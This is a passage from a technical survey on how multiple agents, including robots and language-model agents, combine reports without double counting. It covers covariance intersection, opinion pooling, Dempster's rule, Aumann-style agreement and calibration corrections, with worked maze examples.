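Suppose a third message says that (2,3) is a wall, but its sender is only repeating what agent 1 said. If the listener treats it as a new observation, it multiplies the odds by 9 again, from 0.964 to 8.68, which raises the probability of a wall from 49% to about 90%. Λ becomes 3.01, just over the limit, so the agents stop looking and accept the wall even though no one has made a new observation.

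This mistake can happen with only two agents. In the row-and-column mix-up, one copy of grok-3 made a claim, its partner repeated it, and the first copy took the repetition as confirmation. Robots that pass estimates around a network face the same problem, which *Exploiting Structure for Optimal Multi-Agent Bayesian Decentralized Estimation* (2023) calls "rumor propagation". They can avoid it by recording which data went into each estimate, but that becomes cumbersome in large networks.

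The listener cannot generally detect a copy from the messages alone. Bara (2026), in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, proves this for reports of any kind. In the maze, the correct answer is 90% if the third message comes from an agent that made its own observation and is also right 90% of the time, but 49% if the message is a copy. The wording can be the same in both cases, so no rule based only on the messages can give the correct answer in both.

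Bara also tested how much harm copies do by giving language-model agents synthetic documents and combining their reports as if they were independent. With one report on one document, the true value fell within the calculated uncertainty range 94.0% of the time. With 32 reports on the same document, this dropped to 26.3%, because the extra reports narrowed the range without adding evidence. Drawing the same number of reports from more documents closed the gap.

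Reports from one source are not always worthless, however. Two agents that read the same blurred map may make different mistakes, and comparing their readings then helps. If the errors are normally distributed with equal variances and every pair has a correlation of ρ, k reports are worth

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With ρ = 0.5, two reports are worth 1.33, and no number of them is ever worth more than 2. Bara estimated a correlation of 0.719 between the errors that an agent made in repeated readings of the same document. By this formula, 32 readings reduce reading errors no better than about 1.4 independent readings would.

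*Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) calculates the corresponding values for yes-or-no reports. In its model, each source observes a hidden fact and issues three reports, each right 65% of the time. The table shows how much evidence three agreeing reports provide as the correlation between their errors rises. The last column applies these values to a prior of 50%.

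| Correlation within the source | Worth in independent reports | Resulting probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 86% |
| 0.3 | 1.70 | 74% |
| 0.6 | 1.27 | 69% |
| 1 | 1.00 | 65% |

Even a moderate correlation removes most of the benefit of extra reports. But a listener that always counts each source once is also wrong, except in the bottom row.

### Covariance intersection

Agents that don't know how much evidence they share can prepare for the worst case. Take the readings of 10 m and 14 m again. If c is the covariance of the two errors (positive when they tend to go in the same direction), the error of the average has a variance of

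(4 + 4 + 2c) / 4 = 2 + c/2

The variance is 2 if the errors are independent (c = 0) and 4 if they are identical (c = 4). A robot that doesn't know c cannot safely claim a variance below 4.

*Covariance intersection* extends this reasoning to estimates of several quantities at once. For two estimates x₁ and x₂ with error covariances P₁ and P₂, it gives

P⁻¹ = ωP₁⁻¹ + (1 − ω)P₂⁻¹

x = P [ωP₁⁻¹x₁ + (1 − ω)P₂⁻¹x₂]

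The weight ω lies between 0 and 1, and the agents usually choose it to make P as small as possible. For the two distance readings, P₁ = P₂ = 4, and by symmetry ω = 0.5. Then

P⁻¹ = 0.5 × 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.25, so P = 4

x = 4 × (0.5 × 10/4 + 0.5 × 14/4) = 12

The estimate is still 12 m, but its variance is 4 instead of 2. *Precision* is the inverse of variance, so if the errors were independent, the robots have lost half the precision they could have had. Graf (2026), in *Source-Resolved Collective Cognition in Robotics*, describes this loss as the result of not knowing the correlation, and therefore as a reason to measure it.

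For a single quantity, the method never improves on the more precise reading. If the second robot's variance were 1, the best choice would be ω = 0, which ignores the first robot. The method is more useful when the agents are precise about different things. Suppose a radar measures distance with a variance of 1 and sideways position with a variance of 16, while a camera does the reverse. Covariance intersection gives a variance of about 1.9 in both directions, whereas either sensor alone would leave a variance of 16 in one direction. Assuming the sensors' errors are independent would give 0.94 in both.

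The stated uncertainty is safe for any correlation and any choice of ω, as long as neither robot understates its own error. *Conservative fusion of unbiased partial state estimates* (Trumpf, Zamani and Manzie, 2025) proves that no other unbiased, equally safe linear rule gives a smaller uncertainty. Earlier work had shown this for agents that each estimate the whole state, and the new proof also covers agents that each estimate only part of it, such as robots with partial views.

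The main objection to the method is that it is pessimistic. *State Estimation* (2026) explains that the method treats the estimates as fully correlated and cannot use any independent information they contain. Agents that know part of the overlap can do better. Iyer and colleagues split each camera's variance into an independent part and a part that comes from shared calibration. They reduce the independent part by averaging the estimates, then add the shared part back once. If 3 of each robot's 4 units of variance were independent, the combined variance would be 3/2 + 1 = 2.5. Averaging a hundred such cameras would still leave a variance above 1, because they would all share the same calibration error.

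Covariance intersection does not resolve a conflict either. It combines the readings of 10 m and 20 m into an estimate of 15 m with a variance of 4, which is too small if one sensor is broken. The table compares the variances from the three methods.

| Readings | Average | Assuming independence | Covariance intersection | Covariance union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m and 14 m | 12 m | 2 | 4 | 8 |
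| 10 m and 20 m | 15 m | 2 | 4 | 29 |

### Averaging probabilities

Agents often know only each other's probabilities and not the evidence behind them. *Opinion pooling* combines such probabilities directly. *Confidence Composition for Multiagent Language Model Systems* (2026) describes two common forms. *Linear pooling* takes a weighted average of the probabilities, while *logarithmic pooling* averages their logarithms and rescales the result so that the probabilities add up to 1. For a yes-or-no question, with weight w on agent 1, they are

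linear: p = w p₁ + (1 − w) p₂

logarithmic: odds = odds₁ʷ × odds₂¹⁻ʷ

The table compares both, with equal weights, against Bayesian fusion for a cell in the maze. The Bayesian column assumes that both agents started from a 30% prior and have independent evidence.

| Agent 1's probability of a wall | Agent 2's | Linear | Logarithmic | Bayesian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 79% | 10% | 45% | 39% | 49% |
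| 79% | 79% | 79% | 79% | 97% |
| 99% | 30% | 64% | 87% | 99% |
| 0% | 90% | 45% | 0% | 0% |

In the second row, both agents have seen evidence of a wall. Pooling leaves the probability at 79%, which is right if both rely on the same observation. If they made separate observations, the combined probability should be higher.

In the third row, which is typical of complementary views, agent 1's map shows a wall in a cell that is hidden on agent 2's map, so agent 2 can only report the prior. Bayesian fusion leaves agent 1's 99% unchanged because agent 2 has added no evidence. Both forms of equal-weight pooling lower the probability because they give agent 2's prior the same weight as agent 1's belief, which is based on an observation. Agents that pool their beliefs about a split maze would therefore need to set the weights separately for each cell, depending on which agent can see it.

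In the last row, agent 1 rules out a wall completely. Logarithmic pooling and Bayesian fusion let that report override the other agent's, even if agent 1 has misread its map. Linear pooling still counts the other agent's report, so one overconfident agent distorts the combined estimate less.

When one robot estimates that the wall is near 10 m and the other that it is near 20 m, linear pooling keeps both possibilities and gives little probability to the distances between them, while logarithmic pooling produces a single peak at 15 m with a variance of 4. Covariance intersection gives the same answer as logarithmic pooling because the two methods are mathematically identical for normally distributed estimates. Linear pooling is therefore safer when one agent is probably wrong, and logarithmic pooling is safer when both are roughly right.

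### Dempster's rule and Zadeh's counterexample

A 30% probability of a wall can mean that an agent has seen weak evidence against a wall or that it has seen nothing. *Dempster–Shafer theory*, developed by the statisticians Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer, distinguishes these cases. An agent distributes a total *mass* of 1 over sets of possibilities. It can put mass on "wall", on "path", or, for evidence that favors neither, on "wall or path". An agent whose map hides the cell puts all its mass on "wall or path".

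*Dempster's rule* combines two agents' masses by multiplying them and assigning each product to the possibilities that the two sets have in common:

m(A) = [Σ m₁(B) m₂(C)] / (1 − K), summed over all B and C whose overlap is A

K measures the conflict by adding up the products for which B and C do not overlap. Suppose agent 1 puts 0.8 on "wall" and 0.2 on "wall or path", and agent 2 puts 0.6 on "path" and 0.4 on "wall or path".

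| Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Product | Supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| wall | path | 0.48 | nothing (conflict) |
| wall | wall or path | 0.32 | wall |
| wall or path | path | 0.12 | path |
| wall or path | wall or path | 0.08 | wall or path |

The rule discards the conflicting 0.48 and divides the remaining masses by 0.52. This leaves 0.62 for a wall, 0.23 for a path and 0.15 undecided. If agent 2's map had no information about the cell, agent 1's masses would not change, whereas pooling would dilute them.

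In 1979, the computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh showed that the rule can give a bad result when it discards almost everything. In his example, one doctor thinks a patient has a brain tumor (0.99) or possibly meningitis (0.01), and another thinks the patient has a concussion (0.99) or possibly meningitis (0.01). Meningitis is the only diagnosis both consider possible, and its product is 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. The conflict K is 0.9999, so the rule divides this product by 1 − K, which is also 0.0001. Meningitis therefore gets a belief of 1, although both doctors thought it very unlikely.

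Defenders of the rule reply that the answer makes sense if the masses express constraints. If two friends each accept only two films and share only one choice, they should see that film, even if neither likes it much. A diagnosis is different because one of the doctors may be wrong.

The zeros cause this problem, which is not specific to Dempster's rule. Bayesian fusion with equal priors gives the same result from these numbers. If each doctor gave a probability of 0.001 to the other's preferred diagnosis and 0.989 to their own, meningitis would fall from 100% to about 5%, and the tumor and the concussion would get about 48% each. Agents should therefore avoid ruling anything out unless they cannot be wrong, and treat a K close to 1 as a warning that a source has failed.

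Dempster's rule also assumes independent evidence. If a listener counts agent 1's report twice, the mass for a wall rises from 0.8 to 0.96. A variant called the *cautious rule* avoids this, and Shao and colleagues group it with covariance intersection as a method for evidence that may overlap.

### Merging logical claims

Sometimes agents give no numbers, only statements such as "(3,2) and (3,3) are both walls". *Belief merging* selects the possible states of the environment closest to all the agents' statements. A simple measure of distance is the number of cells on which a state and an agent's report differ. Suppose agents 1 and 2 report that cells A and B are both walls, and agent 3 reports that both are open.

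| Possible state | Distance from agent 1 | From agent 2 | From agent 3 | Total | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B are walls | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Only A is a wall | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Only B is a wall | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Both are open | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 2 |

Minimizing the total distance selects two walls, as a majority vote would. Minimizing the largest distance selects exactly one wall, because each agent's report then differs from the result by at most one cell, but it doesn't determine which cell has the wall. This is a strange estimate of the facts, since all three agents reported that the cells were alike, though it may be a fair compromise between people's wishes.

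With only two agents, the total distance cannot decide between conflicting reports. If one agent reports two walls and the other reports none, all four possible states have a total distance of 2. The majority is also weak evidence if agent 2 copied agent 1, so double counting affects logical merging too.

The method's strength is that it can enforce rules the environment must obey. If the agents know that the maze has a route to the goal and that every route passes through A or B, at least one of those cells must be open, which excludes the first row. Both criteria then select exactly one wall, and agents 1 and 2 learn that they have made a mistake despite being in the majority.

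### Why language-model agents seldom supply what the rules need

The table lists what each method needs to know, and what happens if one report is secretly a copy of another.

| Method | What it needs to know | Effect of a hidden copy |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian fusion | The prior, both error rates of each agent, and any dependence between reports | Too much confidence |
| Covariance intersection | A variance for each estimate that is not too small | None on safety |
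| Opinion pooling | Meaningful probabilities and a weight for each agent | Extra weight for the copied agent |
| Dempster's rule | Masses based on independent evidence | Too much confidence |
| Belief merging | Claims in a shared language and any known constraints | An extra vote for the copied agent, if the total decides |

Engineers can measure a distance sensor's variance by pointing it at objects whose positions they know, but a language model that says "(2,3) is open" usually gives no error rate. Researchers can ask it for a probability or calculate one from the probabilities it assigns to words, but the number is useful for fusion only if it is well *calibrated*, meaning that claims made with 80% confidence are true about 80% of the time. In *CollabSim*, the always-right and always-wrong models were about equally confident, so fusion rules would have given them almost equal weight.

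Error rates also depend on the kind of claim. A model may copy a map reliably but miscount its position, so one overall error rate can mislead. *Split the Labor* (2026) proposes using language models only to interpret the sources, and a fixed formula to combine them using two error rates for each group of sources. The formula matches Bayes' rule only if those rates are exact and the claims are conditionally independent, among other conditions. Someone must therefore estimate the rates first, either by testing the sources on questions with known answers or by using patterns of agreement among several sources.

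The same formula can be used when an agent doesn't mention a cell, because silence can also be evidence. If an agent mentions 90% of the walls on its map and wrongly reports walls in 10% of open cells, its silence about a cell lowers the probability of a wall there from 30% to about 5%. But if the cell is hidden on the agent's map, its silence isn't evidence either way. The listener therefore has to know which cells the agent could see, and agents that describe their maps piecemeal do not make this clear.

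Agents' reports may not be independent even when each agent has observed the environment itself. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) notes that models with shared training data can converge on the same wrong answer through similar reasoning. If a shared flaw misleads all copies of a model on one question in ten, a vote among them can be right at most 90% of the time, however many copies vote. Using different models may reduce this problem, but *Multi-agent decision making* cautions that their training data may also overlap.

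Agents cannot tell where reports came from by checking whether they sound alike. Bara tested a program that grouped similar reports and treated each group as one source. Changing how the reports presented the same evidence altered the average number of groups by 1.4. A fourfold change in the number of true sources altered it by only 0.04, within the margin of error. To avoid counting the same evidence twice, agents need to pass on *provenance*, a record of who observed each fact, when, and whether they saw it, inferred it or heard it from someone else.

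Some language models can use this information very well when they receive it. Shao and colleagues gave four models six reports from two sources and told them how reliable and how dependent the reports were. They also tried telling the models to count each source only once. When the reports were in fact independent, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol followed this instruction in all 744 cases, and their average squared error rose by 0.044. Counting each source only once produces almost exactly that much error by itself, so their answers without the instruction must have been nearly perfect. With the instruction, they were typically off by about 21 percentage points.

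Weaker models responded differently. OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna followed the rule closely in only 165 of the 744 cases, but its answers improved slightly. For Claude Haiku 5.5, the instruction increased the error by 0.030 when the reports were independent and reduced it by the same amount when they were copies.

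## Reaching agreement by exchanging probabilities

Bayesian fusion requires a listener to know how reliable each report is. Agents can also tell each other how likely they think a wall is, update on what they hear, and repeat. Under certain conditions, this always ends in agreement, but they may agree on a worse answer than their combined evidence supports.

### Aumann's theorem

Aumann (1976), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, proved that two people cannot knowingly hold different probabilities for the same event if three conditions are met:

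- *Common prior*: before observing anything, both assign the same probability to every possible state.
- *Bayesian updating*: each rules out the states that contradict its observations and rescales the probabilities of the rest.
- *Common knowledge*: each knows both probabilities, knows that the other knows them, knows that the other knows this, and so on without end.

Suppose the maze has six equally likely layouts, and (2,3) is a wall in layouts 1 and 4. Each agent can tell from its map which of two groups of layouts contains the true one. These two groups are the agent's *partition*, and both agents know both partitions.

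| | Possible groups | Probability of a wall in each group |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | {1, 2, 3} or {4, 5, 6} | 1/3 |
| Agent 2 | {1, 5, 6} or {2, 3, 4} | 1/3 |

Every group contains exactly one layout with the wall, so each agent assigns the wall a probability of 1/3 whatever its map shows. This makes the probabilities common knowledge.

To see why the two probabilities must be equal, suppose agent 2's probability were q in both of its groups. These groups cover all six layouts, so 6q layouts would have the wall. Agent 1's groups cover the same six layouts, and its probability of 1/3 means that 6 × 1/3 = 2 of them have the wall, so q must be 1/3. The general proof is similar. If the probabilities are common knowledge, some set of states consists of whole groups from each partition, and each agent's probability is the same in all of its groups within that set. That probability must equal the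 probability for the whole set, which is the same for both agents.

Two agents can know each other's probabilities and still disagree. Suppose the environment has nine equally likely layouts, the wall is present only in layouts 3 and 4, and the true layout is 1.

| | Possible groups | Probability of a wall |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | {1, 2, 3}, {4, 5, 6} or {7, 8, 9} | 1/3, 1/3 or 0 |
| Agent 2 | {1, 2, 3, 4}, {5, 6, 7, 8} or {9} | 1/2, 0 or 0 |

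Agent 1's probability is 1/3 and agent 2's is 1/2. Each can work out the other's probability, yet they disagree. Agent 2 cannot rule out layout 4. In that layout, agent 1 would think layouts 5 and 6 possible, and in both of those agent 2's probability would be 0. So agent 2 does not know that agent 1 knows agent 2's probability, and the probabilities are not common knowledge.

### How the exchange works

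Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (1982) proved in *We Can't Disagree Forever* that two agents in this position will agree after a finite number of steps if they take turns stating their current probabilities. With the nine layouts, the exchange goes as follows.

| Step | Statement | Layouts it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agent 1: 1/3 | 7, 8 and 9, where agent 1 would have said 0 |
| 2 | Agent 2: 1/2 | 5 and 6, where agent 2 would have said 0 |
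| 3 | Agent 1: 1/3 | 4, where agent 1 would now be certain of a wall |
| 4 | Agent 2: 1/3 | none |

The listener learns nothing new about the layout from either of the first two statements. But the statements establish what both agents know, so when agent 1 repeats its figure at step 3, agent 2 can infer that the layout is not 4. Agent 2 then lowers its probability to 1/3.

Each agent uses the other's probability to infer what the other must have observed, instead of settling on a figure midway between the two, as the forum post *Probability Space & Aumann Agreement* explains. As a result, if Bob gives an event a probability of 5% and Alice replies that hers is 90%, she should expect Bob's next figure to be 90% on average, though it may turn out higher or lower (Aaronson, 2005, *The Complexity of Agreement*).

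*Rational Dialogues* (Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis, 2023) notes that two agents can each repeat a different probability any number of times and then suddenly agree, so the probabilities may give no sign that agreement is near. The paper also proves that almost any finite series of probabilities could be the start of a rational exchange. The only exception is a series in which one agent claims certainty and the other does not immediately agree. In one example, the agents say 1/4 four times in a row and then both say 3/4.

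An agent's stated probabilities alone cannot show whether it is being stubborn or reasoning correctly. Matching probabilities also do not show that the exchange is finished, so agents that stop as soon as their probabilities match may stop too early.

### Agreeing on less than the evidence shows

With the six layouts, the agents agree on 1/3 from the start, and repeating this figure changes nothing. They would be certain in every case if they described their maps instead. If the true layout is 1, agent 1's group is {1, 2, 3} and agent 2's is {1, 5, 6}. Only layout 1 is in both, so there must be a wall. If the true layout is 2, the groups share layouts 2 and 3, neither of which has the wall. Stating only probabilities caused the same problem for the agents that each saw one connector and both reported a 50% chance of a match.

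Two agents can exchange probabilities and agree without learning what the other observed. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis call such cases rare, because an agent's exact probability usually reveals what it observed. An online forum review of *We Can't Disagree Forever* illustrates this with dice. Two agents each roll a fair die that the other cannot see. Both give a probability of 1/6 that the numbers match, whatever they roll, so they learn nothing from each other. If each number instead has a slightly different chance of coming up, between 16.4% and 17.0%, an agent's probability reveals what it rolled.

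This works only if the agents state exact figures. If they rounded to whole percentages, they would say 16% or 17% and lose most of the information. Ties may also be common in artificial environments, where designers often make many possibilities equally likely.

Another example from the review shows how agents can learn from each other even when they already agree. A coin is equally likely to favor heads or tails, and it lands on its favored side 90% of the time. Someone flips it twice, and each agent sees one of the flips, chosen at random, without knowing which one the other saw. Both see heads, so each is 90% sure that the coin favors heads. When they tell each other this, their confidence rises to about 94%, because they may have seen different flips. If they also said which flip they saw, they would be 90% sure if it was the same flip and about 99% sure if it wasn't. The 94% figure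 is correct for agents that can't tell whether they are counting the same flip twice, but sharing the provenance of their observations would give them a more accurate one.

### How many messages are needed

Aaronson asked how long agents with a common prior need to talk. He counts them as agreeing if their probabilities p₁ and p₂ rarely differ by much:

P(|p₁ − p₂| > ε) ≤ δ

Scott Aaronson proved that two agents who start with the same prior and take turns sending each other their current probabilities need at most 1/(δε²) messages to come within ε of each other with probability at least 1 − δ. For example, agents that want to be within 0.1 of each other in at least 90% of cases need at most 1 / (0.1 × 0.01) = 1,000 messages. The limit does not depend on how much either agent has observed.

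The proof tracks the square of the agents' probabilities, averaged over all possible states. While the agents do not meet the condition, each message raises this average by more than δε². The average cannot exceed 1, so there are at most 1/(δε²) such messages. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) instead measures disagreement by the average squared difference, and the number of steps is then at most proportional to 1/ε.

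The agents do not have to send exact probabilities. Each can work out the probability an outsider would assign after hearing every message but seeing neither map, then say whether its own is higher, lower or about the same. Each message takes two bits, and the number of messages still grows in proportion to 1/(δε²), although the constant in Aaronson's proof is 3,072.

This guarantee is of little use in a six-by-six maze, because each agent sees only about 18 cells and they can exchange everything they know in about 36 yes-or-no statements. It matters more when observations are too large to send, such as hours of video.

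Aaronson also found a case in which taking turns requires nearly 1/ε² messages, because each message resolves one disagreement and creates another. A different method needs only two messages in the same case, each about 11 bits long if the agents accept a 50% chance of failure (δ = 0.5). The agents randomize some of these bits, with later bits more likely to be random.

This noise helps because the agents only need to agree with each other. They agree sooner by leaving out most of their observations, but this would work poorly if they needed to avoid walls.

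Calculating the probabilities can also be hard. Aaronson describes a way to approximate them that does not take longer as the observations grow. However, its running time is exponential in 1/ε⁶, and he acknowledges that it is impractical.

### Different priors

Without a common prior, the guarantees are much weaker. Nayebi (2025), in *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, studied N agents that have to agree on M questions, with at most D possible states for each question. He proved that the number of messages they need grows no faster than

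MN²D + M³N⁷ / (ε²δ²)

For two agents and one question, the upper limit on the number of messages is proportional to D + 1/(ε²δ²). For a six-by-six maze with a known start and goal, D is 2³⁴, or about 17 billion possible layouts, which makes the guarantee useless in practice, although the agents may need far fewer messages than the limit. Nayebi also proves a lower bound, which implies that no method can reach agreement quickly when the number of agents or questions is exponentially large. His guarantees become exponentially worse when the agents have limited computing power and their messages are noisy.

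Agents in the split maze can avoid this problem by exchanging their maps. Once they know every cell, their priors no longer matter, provided that neither had ruled out the true layout. Different priors remain a problem when the combined observations leave the answer uncertain.

### Can people with common priors agree to disagree?

*Uncommon Knowledge*, a dissertation by the philosopher Harvey Lederman, argues that a common prior is not enough for Aumann's conclusion, even if both agents in fact update correctly and their probabilities are common knowledge. The proof also assumes that all of the following are common knowledge:

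- which prior the agents share
- that both update by Bayes' rule
- that an agent which knows something also knows that it knows it
- that the agents update only on true information.

Relaxing any of these assumptions can let the agents disagree openly. Suppose there are six equally likely layouts, with a wall in layouts 1 and 6, and the true layout is 1. Agent 1's groups are {1, 2, 3} and {4, 5, 6}, so its probability of a wall is 1/3. Agent 2's groups are {1, 2} and {3, 4, 5, 6}, so it correctly says 1/2.

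If agent 1 knew that agent 2 always followed Bayes' rule, it could infer that agent 2's group was {1, 2}, because the other group would give 1/4. Agent 1 would then change its own probability from 1/3 to 1/2. But suppose it is common knowledge that agent 2 would give layout 6 too much weight in the other group and report 1/2 there too. Agent 1 then can't infer agent 2's group from its report, so they continue to disagree, with agent 1 at 1/3 and agent 2 at 1/2, even though both have updated correctly from the same prior.

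This limits what follows from a disagreement between real agents, but it does not refute the theorem, because Aumann's formal model includes the extra assumptions. A language model often has no good reason to assume that its partner follows Bayes' rule, even if the partner is a copy of itself, so it may be unable to tell what observation led to the partner's probability.

### When messages can get lost

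Agents also need to communicate reliably for their probabilities to become common knowledge. The *coordinated attack problem* shows why. Two generals are camped on different hills above an enemy. They win if they attack together, but a general who attacks alone loses. They can communicate only by sending a messenger, whom the enemy may capture.

Suppose the first general sends a message proposing an attack at dawn. If it arrives, the second general knows the plan, but the first does not know that it arrived. The second therefore sends a confirmation, but doesn't know whether that arrives, so the first has to confirm the confirmation. Each delivered message adds a level of knowledge about what the other general knows. Common knowledge requires infinitely many levels, so no finite number of messages is enough. Two robots negotiating over an unreliable radio link have the same problem.

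A common argument concludes that the generals should never attack. Lederman considers this absurd. After seventeen successful messages, it would be strange for them to go home because they still lacked common knowledge. Each only has to be sufficiently confident that the other will attack. If a joint attack gains M, a lone attack loses L, and the other general attacks with probability p, attacking is worthwhile when

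pM > (1 − p)L, or p > L / (L + M)

If a lone attack is nine times as bad as a joint attack is good, the first general should attack only if p, the probability that the second general will attack, exceeds 90%. Suppose each message arrives 90% of the time, and the first general has sent two messages and received a reply to the first. He thinks the second general will attack with probability 95% if both messages arrived and 60% if only the first did. Then p = 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.60 = 91.5%, so he should attack.

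Agreement doesn't require perfect common knowledge either. The game theorists Dov Monderer and Dov Samet showed in 1989 that two agents' probabilities must be close if both agents are nearly certain what those probabilities are, nearly certain that the other is nearly certain, and so on. Two language models that share a complete transcript can usually assume that both have received every message, but not if the system shortens or summarizes the transcript for one of them.

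### Calibration instead of full rationality

Real agents seldom meet Aumann's conditions. *Tractable Agreement Protocols* (2024), by Collina and colleagues, replaces Bayesian rationality with forms of calibration, which researchers can test against past results. One of these is *conversation calibration*. It requires an agent's probabilities to remain accurate when the cases are sorted by what its partner said just before:

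P(a is correct | pₖ, pₖ₋₁) = pₖ(a)

Here pₖ(a) is the probability that the speaker in round k assigns to answer a, and pₖ₋₁ is the partner's previous message. Ordinary calibration does not account for that message. Suppose agent 2 assigned a 50% probability to a wall in 200 past cases.

| Agent 1 had just said | Agent 2 replied | Cases | Walls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 50% | 100 | 70 |
| 20% | 50% | 100 | 30 |

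Half of the 200 cells were walls, so agent 2 was calibrated in the ordinary sense. But it ignored useful information from agent 1. To be conversation-calibrated, it should have said 70% in the first group and 30% in the second.

Conversation calibration makes lasting disagreement difficult. If agent 2's probabilities are accurate on average over the occasions when it would choose a different action from the one agent 1 has just proposed, switching to agent 2's choice on those occasions improves the results by as much as agent 2 expects. Each round with substantial disagreement therefore improves the average result, which cannot keep improving forever. The reasoning resembles Aaronson's proof, but it requires neither a common prior nor knowledge of how the other agent thinks. However, it guarantees good results only on average over many cases, so the agents may still be wrong about a particular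 maze.

### Stating probabilities or proposing actions

An agent that only proposes an action doesn't reveal how strongly it prefers that action. Shi and colleagues show how this can prevent agents from combining what they know. In their *chained-parity* problem, there are hidden values b₁, b₂ and b₃, each equally likely to be +1 or −1. Agent 1 sees b₁ and b₃, and agent 2 sees b₂. They have to choose between actions 1 and 0. The probability that action 1 is correct is

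p = 0.5 + 0.20 b₁ + 0.15 b₁b₂ + 0.10 b₁b₂b₃

Suppose the values are +1, −1 and +1. The speaker can leave out any term with a value it does not know, because that term averages to zero. If the agents exchange probabilities, the conversation goes as follows.

| Round | Speaker | What the speaker knows | Probability of action 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agent 1 | b₁ = +1, but not b₂ | 0.5 + 0.20 = 0.70 |
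| 2 | Agent 2 | b₂ = −1, and b₁ = +1 from hearing 0.70 | 0.70 − 0.15 = 0.55 |
| 3 | Agent 1 | b₂ = −1 from hearing 0.55, and b₃ = +1 | 0.55 − 0.10 = 0.45 |

The last figure is below 0.5, so the agents choose action 0, which is the best choice given all three values. They could not have reached this choice by compromising between their initial probabilities of 0.70 for agent 1 and 0.50 for agent 2.

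If the agents exchange only actions, agent 1 proposes action 1, and agent 2 infers that b₁ = +1. Agent 2 then also proposes action 1, as it would whether b₂ was +1 (0.85) or −1 (0.55). Agent 1 therefore learns nothing about b₂ and proposes action 1 again, and further rounds change nothing.

Agents that exchange actions always repeat the first proposal. This differs from the best choice given all the information whenever b₂ = −1 and b₃ = +1, which happens a quarter of the time. These cases are close calls, so accuracy falls only modestly. Averaged over all possible values, the chosen action is correct 72.5% of the time if the agents exchange probabilities and 70% if they exchange actions.

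### When the stated probabilities are biased

The advantage of probabilities depends on how accurately agents state them. Shi and colleagues model two common biases of language models, poorly judged confidence and a tendency to lean toward what the partner has just said:

stated pₖ = 0.5 + c(pₖ − 0.5) + λ(pₖ₋₁ − 0.5)

An unbiased agent has c = 1 and λ = 0. Suppose agent 1 correctly says 0.70 in the first round, but agent 2 has c = 0.9 and λ = 0.8. Instead of 0.55, agent 2 says

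0.5 + 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.8 × 0.20 = 0.705

Agent 1 knows that an unbiased partner would have said either 0.55 or 0.85. Since 0.705 is slightly closer to 0.85, the agent wrongly concludes that b₂ = +1. It then calculates a final probability of 0.95 instead of 0.45.

The system can correct this error using a record of past cases. In the cases where agent 1 said 0.70 and agent 2 replied 0.705, action 1 was correct about 55% of the time, so the system can replace 0.705 with 0.55 before passing it on. Shi and colleagues prove that, with enough data, this correction recovers the exact probabilities in the chained-parity problem for any c above zero and any λ that keep the stated figures between 0 and 1.

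### Results in the maze

Shi and colleagues then tested these ideas on the split maze, using six-by-six mazes with only one correct route. The agents exchanged four rounds of messages before every move, and one wrong move ended the game.

Small neural networks were first trained to predict the next move in a maze, with each network seeing only half of it. Each round used a newly trained network, so any improvement from one round to the next had to come from the messages. Success rose steadily when the networks exchanged probabilities but not when they exchanged actions. In one position where the correct move was down, the first network gave moving right a probability of 49% and moving down 39%. The second network, which saw the other half of the maze, gave moving down 89%, and by the fourth round this had risen to 99%.

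When the researchers added the two biases, success fell from round to round. They recovered nearly all of the loss by correcting each network's probabilities using its own message and its partner's previous message.

They also tested four OpenAI language models (GPT-5, GPT-4.1-mini, and the mini and nano versions of GPT-5.4) on 30 mazes with 10 runs each. Asking for probabilities instead of actions helped GPT-4.1-mini slightly, while the other three did about equally well or worse. The researchers then used 100 other mazes with known solutions to train a small network to correct the stated probabilities. With these corrections, each model's average success rate after four rounds was at least double its rate with the raw probabilities.

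This improvement could come from only a small gain in accuracy on each move, because a pair has to get every move right. If the moves are independent, raising the accuracy of each move from 80% to 86% doubles the chance of completing a ten-move route, from 11% to 22%. The models were also still far less successful than the networks trained on mazes.

Some of the gain had little to do with combining evidence. Since the route ran from the top left to the bottom right, the correct move was down or right 97% of the time. To see how much this mattered, the researchers replaced a model's probabilities with 50% for down and 50% for right whenever it preferred up or left. For GPT-5.4-nano, this rule worked about as well as the trained correction, which suggests that much of the model's improvement came from learning which moves are common. For GPT-5, the trained correction did slightly better than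 the rule after several rounds. Mazes in which all four directions are equally common would give a clearer test.

The researchers also estimated probabilities by asking a model the same question ten times and counting its answers. This helped GPT-4.1-mini about as much as the trained correction did, but it did not help GPT-5.4-nano, whose repeated answers were often overconfident. The correction requires only one answer per message, but training it requires collecting past cases with known solutions.

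Finally, the researchers let GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5.4-nano send full written messages. The success rate was close to zero in every round, even though GPT-5.4-nano solved more than 85% of the mazes when it saw the whole map. But each agent received only its partner's latest message, and the conversation restarted after every move, so the agents had little opportunity to build a shared map the way the strongest pairs in Davidson and colleagues' study did.

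## Keeping the shared model up to date

Something two agents agree on can stop being true. Suppose one robot sees a cup on the kitchen table at 10:00, and another sees it in the sink at 10:05. The cup can be in only one place now, so the robots have to decide which location to keep in their shared model.

### Revision and update

When two robots report a cup in different places, the right response depends on why the reports differ. If someone moved the cup from the table to the sink between the two observations, both robots were right, and the shared model needs an *update*, which should follow the newest report. If nobody touched the cup, one robot made a mistake, and the model may need a *revision*, because one of the two locations was never correct. In that case the time of each report is irrelevant, and the robots should weigh the reports by their reliability.

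Robots often don't know which of these happened, but they can estimate how likely each one is. Suppose the cup is always on the table or in the sink, with equal probability at 10:00. The first robot stands beside the table and names the right place 95% of the time. The second looks from across the room and is right 80% of the time. Let m be the probability that someone moved the cup from one place to the other between the sightings.

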